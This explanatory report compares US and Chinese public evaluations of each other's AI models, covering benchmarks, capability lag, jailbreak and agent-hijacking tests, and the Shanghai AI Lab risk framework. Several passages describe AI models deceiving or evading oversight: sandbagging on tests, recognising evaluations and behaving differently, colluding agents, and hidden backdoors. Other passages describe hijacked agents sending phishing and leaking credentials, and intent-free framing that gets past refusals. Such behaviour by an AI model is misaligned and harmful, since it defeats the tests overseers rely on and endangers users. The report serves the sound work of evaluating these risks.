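# US and Chinese public evaluations of each other's AI models: do they inform, provoke or replace dialogue?

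## What is a one-sided evaluation of a rival's AI model, and when does it amount to an exchange?

On June 16, 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai released a language model called GLM-5.2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, downloaded the model and ran it on its own cloud servers, without sending any queries to Z.ai's service. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, put the model roughly level with an American one released six months earlier.

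A one-sided evaluation is a test of another country's AI model, run and published without that country's agreement or participation. The country that runs the test doesn't have to give anything in return for what it learns. CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025, and Chinese laboratories and safety groups have published tests that include American models.

### How the tests work

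Most of these evaluations rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. ExploitBench, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable build of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and has to write the most powerful attack it can. The score depends on how many of 16 markers the model reaches, from reproducing a crash to running code of the attacker's choice.

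ExploitBench is public, so a developer could train on its tasks, knowingly or not, and a good score might then reflect memorization more than skill. CAISI therefore also keeps benchmarks whose tasks it does not publish.

CAISI combines results from many benchmarks into one number using Item Response Theory, a method psychologists developed for human exams. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). CAISI chooses the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On its charts, 400 more points of capability means ten times the odds of solving a task, so a model that solves half the tasks at a given difficulty would solve about 91% of them with 400 more points. CAISI also uses this scale to calculate the capability lag, the number of months between a leading model's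 release and the release of a rival model that performs equally well. For GLM-5.2, the lag was about six months overall and four on cyber tasks.

How much a foreign tester can learn about a model depends on how its developer releases it. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 and test it on their own machines. Outsiders can reach a closed model only through the developer's service. The strongest American models are closed, so access is unequal. CAISI can study a Chinese open-weight model for weeks without anyone in Beijing noticing, while a Chinese laboratory that wants to test Anthropic's Claude has to send its questions to Anthropic.

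Capability tests measure the most a model can do, while safeguard tests measure whether it will do harmful things for someone who asks. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and classifiers meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. They interfere with capability tests, because a model that refuses to write an exploit scores nothing even if it could have written one. CAISI therefore measured the capabilities of the leading American models with their outer layer of filters switched off, a configuration the public cannot get, and used the public configuration for the safeguard tests. Neither result means much without the other, because weak safeguards are less worrying on a model that can barely write an exploit than on one that can.

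CAISI's safeguard test for cyber misuse consists of 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose. CAISI first gives the model the requests unaltered, then adds a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. It reports the result for whichever of 30 public jailbreaks works best on that model. It also scores how much relevant detail each answer contains, since a model may stop refusing and still produce nothing useful. The biology test measures compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a high score is evidence that the model will comply but doesn't establish that it is dangerous. For any open-weight model, these figures are a lower bound on the ease of misuse, because a user who holds the weights can alter the model until it no longer refuses.

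In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in data that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a calendar entry, so that the agent works for the attacker instead of its user. CAISI tests for this in a simulated office filled with invented messages and documents. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that when CAISI ran such a test on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Hijacking harms the developer's own customer, whereas a jailbreak typically serves the user and harms someone else. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to read a hijacking result closely, whoever published it.

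### Who runs them

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The department dropped "Safety" from the name in June 2025, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reported, and gave the centre tasks that included assessing "adversary" AI systems. President Trump's AI Action Plan also directed it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models.

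The centre has since changed its name again, in line with a presidential order that federal agencies stop saying "artificial intelligence", which Tom's Hardware describes in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The new name appears on its official web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its evaluations of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 carry the older name, CAISI, which is still the more convenient label. The page also gives the centre the job of working with NIST staff "to ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards, which Chinese readers may find hard to reconcile with its promise of measurement. The centre may also move closer to politics. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing a report in The Information, says that in October 2026 the White House was planning to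 bring in three of the centre's senior officials.

The British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It too was once a "Safety" institute. The minister who renamed it told the UK Parliament that its staff focus on serious AI risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech.

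The Chinese testers are less closely tied to their government. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (Shanghai AI Laboratory) is a government-backed research institute, not a ministry's testing office. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests of 18 models, nine American, eight Chinese and one French, in seven areas of risk, from cyber offence to self-replication. The thresholds come from a framework that the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, a non-governmental AI safety organisation in Beijing. Concordia AI also runs its own monitoring platform, which tracks models from 15 developers in China and abroad. A CAISI evaluation is an official act of the US government, but it is much less clear whether a paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory or a chart from Concordia AI expresses any Chinese government view. An American official who wanted to respond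 to one would have to guess whom to address.

Testers in both countries have used the same tool. CAISI runs its agent tests in Inspect, an open-source testing program that UK AISI developed, and Shanghai AI Lab used it as well. Washington and Beijing did not have to negotiate this, because a third government made the software freely available. This is a small amount of common ground, but more than one might expect.

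### What makes an evaluation one-sided

Developers also publish their own test results, which differ from a one-sided evaluation mainly in who chooses what to test. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. It reported nothing on cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, the subjects a foreign government would most want to know about. CAISI tested all three, and GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software-engineering benchmark.

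CAISI still relied on what Z.ai had made public. It used the company's recommended settings and, for the mathematics tests, a prompt that Z.ai supplies with the model. Without that prompt, scores fell by 5 to 10%. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that its own copy of the model ran properly. A one-sided evaluation can thus depend a good deal on the other side's openness without any contact between the two.

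A test run jointly by two allies can still be one-sided towards a rival. In July 2026 the British and American institutes together tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release. The assessment mentions no role for Moonshot AI or any Chinese institution, so the test was as one-sided towards China as the test of GLM-5.2. The institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of the way Kimi K3 was hosted, a limit that Moonshot AI's cooperation might have removed. American developers do cooperate with CAISI, which examines unreleased models from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) noted, but CAISI has no similar access in China.

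A test that is independent of the developer is one-sided, in the sense meant here, only if the tester also comes from the rival country. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested a DeepSeek model in October 2026 through the same public interface that any customer uses. DeepSeek gave it no money, computing power or special access, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). But both parties are Chinese, so the result does not raise the suspicion that a rival's would. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness, and may behave differently in ordinary use. The same caveat applies to tests of a rival country's models.

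In a structured exchange, two governments or their institutes agree to give each other test methods or findings on set terms. The United States and China may be moving towards one. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

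### When a publication works as an exchange

A one-sided evaluation can serve as an exchange only if it meets five conditions: it reaches the other side, which publication alone does not guarantee; it gives that side new information; that side believes it; that side can act on it; and that side gives something in return. These conditions are this report's own, not drawn from any treaty or standard, and stricter or looser ones would also be defensible.

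An evaluation posted on a public website can easily reach someone on the other side, but it has no named recipient, as it would in a formal exchange, so it may not reach the people who can act on it. A safety engineer at Z.ai can do something about a jailbreak, and an official in Beijing can do something about the rules for releasing models, but neither can do the other's job.

Results that are new to a rival developer are harder for it to verify. Z.ai has the weights of GLM-5.2 and the tasks of ExploitBench, so it can check CAISI's figure by rerunning the test, but it could also have found the figure without CAISI. A score on one of CAISI's private benchmarks is new to Z.ai, which has to take it on trust. Such trust is scarce when the publisher's own government calls the evaluated product "adversary AI", as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did when CAISI released its DeepSeek evaluation.

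People can disbelieve their own country's evaluations too. Zilan Qian observed in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations had consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones over the previous year, yet people in the United States kept describing China as catching up or even winning. It would be rash to assume that American test results change opinion in Beijing when they do so little to change it in Washington.

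A percentage, or a warning that a model can be hijacked, doesn't give a developer enough to act on. With the text of an attack that worked, an engineer can reproduce the fault and test a repair. The same text helps attackers, so a public report has to leave out some of what a confidential one could include, especially on cyber and biological misuse. When a model's weights are open, the developer also cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded, so Z.ai could put better safeguards into its next model but not into every copy of GLM-5.2.

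An evaluation amounts to an exchange only if the other side gives something in return. Two countries can test each other's models without exchanging anything. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, finished its tests on July 10, 2025, almost three months before NIST released the DeepSeek evaluation, so the Chinese results cannot have been a reply to it. The return could be another evaluation, a corrected model with a public note on the flaw, or a confidential answer from one institute to another. A government deciding whether to keep supplying information probably has to require a return, but someone who cares only about safer models could drop the requirement, since a developer can fix a fault without acknowledging the evaluator.

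### Informing, provoking, replacing

These publications might inform the other side. Evidence of this would be a developer repairing a reported weakness or an institute adopting a published method. They might instead provoke the other side to dismiss the findings, respond with its own accusations or make its models harder for foreigners to test. Or they might replace dialogue, if each government could learn from the other's publications what it would otherwise have to negotiate for. Replacement requires all five conditions to hold in both directions, whereas informing can happen with the first four.

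One publication can do more than one of these things, partly because it has several audiences. NIST's release on DeepSeek reported that agents built on the company's models were far easier to hijack than those built on American models. It also quoted Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". DeepSeek's engineers could have used the finding to fix the fault even if Chinese officials took offence at the quotation.

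## What has the US government published about Chinese models?

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI its mandate to publish evaluations of Chinese models. According to NIST, the centre also has to assess how widely people use foreign AI systems, the state of international competition, and any security flaws or "malign foreign influence" in rival products. CAISI's remit is therefore as much about competition as safety, and its first report covered both.

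The centre's current task list, which NIST publishes, gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of risks to focus on. It also includes looking for backdoors, which are hidden malicious behaviours that someone has built into a model. The findings below do not cover backdoors or chemical weapons. The list includes unclassified evaluations and coordination with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, so the US government may well know more about Chinese models than CAISI has published.

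Between September 2025 and September 2026, CAISI published at least six evaluations of Chinese models, one of them with UK AISI.

### DeepSeek in 2025

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published results for three DeepSeek models: R1, its update R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. It compared them with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built privately with universities and federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest DeepSeek model tested, on almost every capability benchmark.

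The size of the lead varied a lot by subject. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* quotes the full report's estimate that the best American model solved 20 to 80% more tasks in software engineering and cyber. These are relative figures, which look larger than differences in percentage points. In CAISI's next evaluation, for example, GPT-5 solved 73.5% of Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking competitions, and V3.1 solved 40%. The gap is 33.5 percentage points, but GPT-5 solved about 84% more tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, Opus 4 led V3.1 by only 90.2% to 89.0%. DeepSeek was much further behind at work that takes many steps, such as finding a weakness in a program and exploiting it, than at answering questions.

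CAISI also concluded that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but it based this on a comparison with only one American model, GPT-5-mini. That model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's V3.1 on average across 13 benchmarks and was cheaper on 11 of them. Cybernews pointed out that CAISI was comparing a huge Chinese model with a fairly small American one. CAISI chose GPT-5-mini because the two performed about equally well, and a customer who wants a certain level of performance has little reason to care how big the model is.

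DeepSeek did worst on security. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI considered R1-0528 the most secure of the three, but attackers were still 12 times more likely, on average, to hijack agents built on it than those built on leading American models. The absolute risk could also be large. According to Cybernews, hijacking attacks got V3.1 to send phishing emails in 48% of cases and GPT-5 in none.

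CAISI also counted how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that it judged inaccurate or misleading. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as the American models did. CAISI also reported that downloads of DeepSeek models from sharing platforms had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Neither finding shows whether a model could help someone break into a network, but the growth in downloads matters indirectly because a model with weak security does more harm when more people build on it.

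### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

The next two reports were shorter and did not cover security. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation on December 12. CAISI judged it the most capable model from a Chinese developer at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

The individual scores are less even than that summary. On the two cyber benchmarks, the Chinese models tied at 40% on Cybench, but Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% to V3.1's 36.7% on CVE-Bench, so whether Chinese cyber capability appeared to be rising depended on the benchmark. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, beating every American model in the comparison, including GPT-5. But on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, it scored 56.2%, only 1.4 points above V3.1 and about ten points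 below Opus 4.

CAISI gave more space to political content. It questioned the model in four languages and measured the share of Communist Party talking points that the model's answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. The Chinese figure was about the same as that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. "Censored" is CAISI's word, but the score counts claims that a model endorses, whereas censorship usually means leaving things out. The breakdown by language is still informative, because a test in English alone would have missed most of the effect. CAISI had added questions since September and warned that the new and old scores were not directly comparable, so the two reports don't establish a trend.

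The same evaluation found that, a month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth of the downloads that DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth of those of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. This means gpt-oss drew at least twice as many downloads as R1 in its first month, so although Chinese models were spreading quickly, an American open-weight model had spread faster.

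CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published the results on May 1. It found the model close to GPT-5 and about eight months behind the American frontier. By then CAISI was summing up capability in a single figure, and V4 Pro scored 800 on its scale, while GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. DeepSeek's own results, on benchmarks it had chosen, put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old.

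The gaps were again largest in cyber and software engineering, and in abstract reasoning, a newly added subject. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles whose rules the model has to work out, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting a program in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a collection of hard hacking challenges, they were 32% and 71%, although CAISI ran only some of those tasks on V4 Pro and estimated its overall score statistically. V4 Pro was no more than three points behind on any of three sets of school competition mathematics.

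CAISI's finding on cost reversed that of the year before. V4 Pro was cheaper than its American reference model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model left after CAISI ruled out those that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, the unit of text by which developers bill. CAISI then compared the two models' costs on tasks that both had solved.

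The list prices help to explain the wide range. DeepSeek charged $1.74 for a million tokens of new input, more than twice OpenAI's $0.75. It charged less for output ($3.48 against $4.50) and far less for input that its servers had already stored (about 1.5 cents against 7.5). A long task that repeatedly sends the model the same material would therefore tend to be cheaper with DeepSeek. CAISI takes its instructions from an administration that wants American models to win, so its decision to publish a result this useful to a Chinese company counts somewhat in its favour.

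The V4 Pro evaluation didn't test jailbreaks or hijacking, where DeepSeek had done worst in 2025, so it couldn't show customers or Chinese officials whether the company had fixed those faults. CAISI did include V4 as a comparison when it tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2, another company's model, that summer, but the few V4 results it charted were a poor substitute for a follow-up evaluation.

### Cyber and biological misuse in the GLM-5.2 report

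CAISI (2026) examined misuse again, in more detail, in its assessment of GLM-5.2. It finished the assessment on July 8, about three weeks after Z.ai released the model, and published it on July 17. The capability results continue the pattern of the earlier reports. A selection appears here, with scores as percentages.

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
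|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Write exploits for browser flaws | 21.4 | no result | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking challenges | 39.3 | 32 (partly estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
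| OTIS AIME 2025 | Solve school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

All five models score so close to the maximum in mathematics that the benchmark can no longer separate them. On ExploitBench, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected users because of its hacking ability.

GLM-5.2's overall lag was six months, down from eight for V4 Pro in a report ten weeks earlier. Part of this apparently rapid progress may come from a change in the tests, because the later calculation left out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly.

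UK AISI's tests support CAISI's estimate that GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.6 in cyber capability. UK AISI reached the same result on short cyber tasks, but found GLM-5.2 closer to the older Opus 4.5 in long simulated attacks. It therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The two institutes work together and share software, so their results aren't fully independent, but their agreement is still better evidence than either result alone.

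The report's most useful finding probably comes from its safeguard tests. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests, with or without a jailbreak, but it never refused on 10 ExploitBench tasks, each allowing up to 300 turns. CAISI attributes the difference to framing. The ExploitBench tasks require a working exploit but don't state any harmful intent, so a user who leaves out the purpose doesn't need a jailbreak. This is hard for a developer to fix because security researchers make the same requests for good reasons, and a model that refused them all would be of little use to defenders.

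GLM-5.2 compared less favourably with American models on biology. It answered more of CAISI's sensitive questions than they did, and its answers contained more relevant detail, although it answered fewer than the other Chinese models tested. The test did not check whether the answers were correct. NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results had given no separate figure for biology, so these results were new information.

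Jailbreaks helped attackers less than one might expect, because they often reduced the relevant detail in GLM-5.2's answers on both cyber and biology. This differs greatly from R1-0528's 94% compliance, but the two results don't establish a trend of improvement, since the models come from different companies and CAISI did not give them the same test.

GLM-5.2 also did well against hijacking. CAISI hid 31 publicly available attack texts, with four malicious goals, in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of them worked. CAISI then used an automated system that writes new attacks tailored to the model under test. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attacks than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The automated test is weaker evidence than the test with public attacks because it covered only one malicious goal and one way of delivering it. Both results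 are still much better than one would have expected from the DeepSeek evaluation less than a year earlier.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Six days after the GLM-5.2 report came out, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 that covered only cyber capabilities. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% on the same benchmark in CAISI's own report. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

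ExploitBench also gives credit for the early stages of an attack, so Kimi K3's score of 32% does not mean that it completed a third of the attacks. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 did not reach the most severe outcome, running code of its own choice, on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. For someone worried about attacks on real browsers, that difference probably matters more than the percentages.

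The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gave it a way in and told it to attack.

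One success in ten attempts is still concerning because an attacker can try again. If the true success rate were 10% and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one success. However, a single success is weak evidence for any particular rate, and the simulation was easier than a real network because it had no defenders and did not penalize Kimi K3 for setting off alarms. On a real network, a failed first attempt might well alert someone and make later attempts less likely to succeed.

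Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes published that finding on July 23, and Moonshot AI planned to release the model's weights by July 27, so the company still had time to respond by delaying the release or adding protections. That option no longer existed for GLM-5.2 or the DeepSeek models when CAISI reported on them.

The Decoder suggested that distillation (training one model on another's outputs) might explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at general tasks. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would pick up little of that skill. The idea is plausible, but the joint assessment did not test it. Copying from Fable also can't be the whole explanation,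 because Chinese models had trailed most clearly on cyber and software tasks in CAISI's first report, long before Fable existed.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, after delaying it two weeks for extra safety testing. CAISI published an assessment of its cyber capabilities on September 17 (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. It estimated that the model was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times (*Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). CAISI had found the same lag for GLM-5.2, so by these estimates Z.ai was keeping pace with the American leaders but not catching up.

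Two private tests had similar results. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so the similar rates fit CAISI's estimate of four months. They also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100% of the time with simple techniques. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in claiming that closed models are safer, so its comparison of GLM-5.3's safeguards with its own calls for some caution. Irregular, a security research firm, found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks.

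### How the coverage has changed

The range of subjects has varied from one evaluation to the next. The table covers the five publications up to July 2026.

| Evaluation | Capability | Cost | Safeguards | Hijacking | Political content | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | Cyber, software, science, mathematics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | Cyber, software, science, mathematics | No | No | No | Yes, in four languages | Yes |
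| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, abstract reasoning | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Cyber, software, science, mathematics | No | Cyber and biology | Yes | No | No |
| Kimi K3, with UK AISI (July 2026) | Cyber | No | Cyber | No | No | No |

The first two evaluations covered political content and adoption, but the next three covered neither. NIST's current task list for the centre still includes foreign influence and the adoption of foreign systems, so a change of mandate can't explain the omission. Speed may be part of the reason, at least for the Kimi K3 assessment, which came out a week after the model. The two July 2026 reports stay much closer than the DeepSeek report did to subjects that both governments might be willing to discuss. A Chinese official might see a finding about exploit development as a technical matter, but could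 hardly see a count of Communist Party talking points that way.

CAISI left safeguards tests out of two reports, then resumed them along with a separate biology test. It resumed hijacking tests only for GLM-5.2. These gaps make it hard to follow a single company. CAISI has measured the capabilities of DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's models more than once, so readers can see how fast they are improving. But it has published only one full report on safeguards and hijacking for DeepSeek, and none for Moonshot AI. The published record therefore shows much more about how powerful Chinese models are becoming than about whether their developers are making them safer.

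Congress has meanwhile taken up some of the subjects that CAISI dropped. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint committee report on Chinese models, based on an investigation rather than a testing programme. According to the report, businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, partly because of their low cost and often in ways that are hard to track. The report also attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. Its foreword compares the situation to that of Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms companies whose equipment the United States later paid to remove from its networks.

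The committee warns in its findings that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". For example, a model could contain a backdoor that stays inactive until a particular trigger activates it, and still get a normal score on every benchmark CAISI has used.

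## What have Chinese institutions published about American models?

Most of what Chinese institutions have published about American models comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Both test American and Chinese models side by side, and neither focuses on the rivalry between the two countries. No Chinese government body appears to have published a counterpart to CAISI's reports.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's first report

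In a July 2025 report, Shanghai AI Lab sorted models using two thresholds. The red line marks an outcome the lab considers intolerable. The yellow line is an early warning, a specific scenario in which a model could help bring about that outcome. Developers can release models below the yellow line (the green zone) normally, with continued monitoring. Models between the two lines (the yellow zone) need stronger protections and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, its developer should suspend development or deployment until the risk is under control.

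None of the 18 models crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. The laboratory followed Google in distinguishing two kinds of cyber risk. A model gives "uplift" when it makes a human attacker more effective, and has "autonomy" when it can carry out an attack from start to finish.

To measure uplift, the laboratory used the 40 hacking tasks in Cybench, which CAISI also used. Each model got a Linux machine with hacking tools and internet access. The model had one run at each task, with a limit of 30 messages and three submitted answers. The laboratory also gave the models multiple-choice tests of security knowledge, including one called CyberMetric. The table shows the results for the main American and Chinese models, with Cybench scores converted into the number of tasks solved.

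| Model | Country | Cybench tasks solved, out of 40 | CyberMetric score, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | China | 10 | 94.6 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | US | 9 | 90.3 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | 9 | 93.0 |
| Anthropic Claude 4 Sonnet, reasoning off | US | 9 | 94.6 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash | US | 8 | 88.8 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | US | 7 | 90.5 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | China | 7 | 88.4 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | China | 4 | 89.5 |
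| Alibaba QwQ-32B | China | 4 | 88.2 |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B | US | 3 | 88.5 |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5-72B | China | 3 | 88.9 |
| Meta Llama 3.1 405B | US | 1 | 88.8 |

CyberMetric, the multiple-choice knowledge test, hardly separates the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B had the same score, but Gemini solved eight hacking tasks and Llama solved one. A government that wanted to know which models could help an attacker would learn very little from the CyberMetric results.

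DeepSeek's R1-0528 came first on Cybench by only one task, and the comparison probably favoured it. The laboratory tested R1-0528 with reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, but tested Claude 4 Sonnet without it. Reasoning can make a large difference to these scores. For example, Qwen3-32B solved two tasks without it and seven with it. The laboratory also described o4-mini, one of the three American models just behind DeepSeek, as a small model. CAISI found a much wider American lead that autumn, partly because it could include GPT-5, which OpenAI released after the laboratory finished testing.

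Nearly all the tasks that the models solved had taken the first human team less than 11 minutes in the original competitions. The two exceptions had taken human teams 42 and 132 minutes. The laboratory suggested that models such as o4-mini might be starting to solve harder tasks. The models also rarely recovered from a mistake. Of the 90 successful solutions, 83 came on the first submission, although each model had three.

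These results support the laboratory's view that the models of mid-2025 were not yet a serious cyber threat. But the 30-message limit weakens the evidence, because a real attacker can let a model work for much longer. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench tasks a year later, it allowed up to 300 turns.

The laboratory also used the Cybench results to calculate a "safety score", which is one minus the share of tasks a model solves. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 22.5% of the tasks, so its safety score was 0.775. Llama 3.1 8B solved none and got a perfect score of 1. The laboratory compared these scores with the models' general capability and concluded that capability and safety have an inherent trade-off.

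Much of this trade-off follows from the definition. A model that is bad at hacking counts as safe even if it would help anyone who asked, and good safeguards don't improve the score of a model that is good at hacking. An American developer could reasonably object to readers treating its model's score as a judgement on its safeguards.

### Biology, chemistry and the other risks

In biology, Shanghai AI Lab tested whether models could find errors in laboratory protocols, a skill that could help someone with little experience make a biological weapon. It also tested their knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry, and how often they refused to share it. The lab could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone for these risks, and said it would need more detailed study to reach a firmer conclusion. This is weaker than a finding that the models are dangerous, but much less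 reassuring than the verdict on cyber offence.

The biology tests would complement CAISI's, which don't check whether a model's answers are right. A model's ability to correct a faulty protocol is better evidence of whether its help would be useful. Someone assessing a particular model's risk would want both results, but the two institutions have so far run their tests on models released about a year apart.

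In most of the other areas, the results depended more on the type of model than on its country. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation because they were good at changing people's opinions. Most were in the green zone for self-replication (copying themselves to other machines without human supervision) and for deception, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone. The deception tests included sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. The laboratory also tested whether groups of AI agents would collude in fraud, but it didn't assign a zone because it considers a model's capabilities alone insufficient to judge this risk.

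The laboratory also noticed that newer models tended to have lower safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. For cyber offence, at least, the lower scores may mean only that newer models were more capable, given how the laboratory calculated them.

### The update of February 2026

Shanghai AI Lab published version 1.5 of the report in February 2026, with tests of 13 models available by the end of January. Five were American: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, xAI's Grok 4, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. The other eight came from six Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai (listed under its older name, Zhipu AI). The tests did not include DeepSeek, whose model had done best on Cybench in 2025.

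The laboratory gave several reasons for the update. One was evidence from METR, an American organisation, that the length of tasks AI agents can complete was doubling about every seven months. Another was the growing use of open models, which by late 2025 handled about a third of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. The laboratory was therefore using American evidence to decide what to test, without any agreement between the two governments.

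The biggest change in the cyber tests was to PACEbench, which simulates more realistic attacks than Cybench does. The February update added 17 complex scenarios, bringing the total to 32 test environments. The laboratory had developed PACEbench with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A model may face a network of several machines without knowing which ones are vulnerable, or may have to combine several weaknesses in one attack. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* describes an earlier test of seven leading models. Some could exploit a single simple weakness, but they did much worse on larger networks, and none got past real defences such as a web application firewall, which filters the traffic reaching a website.

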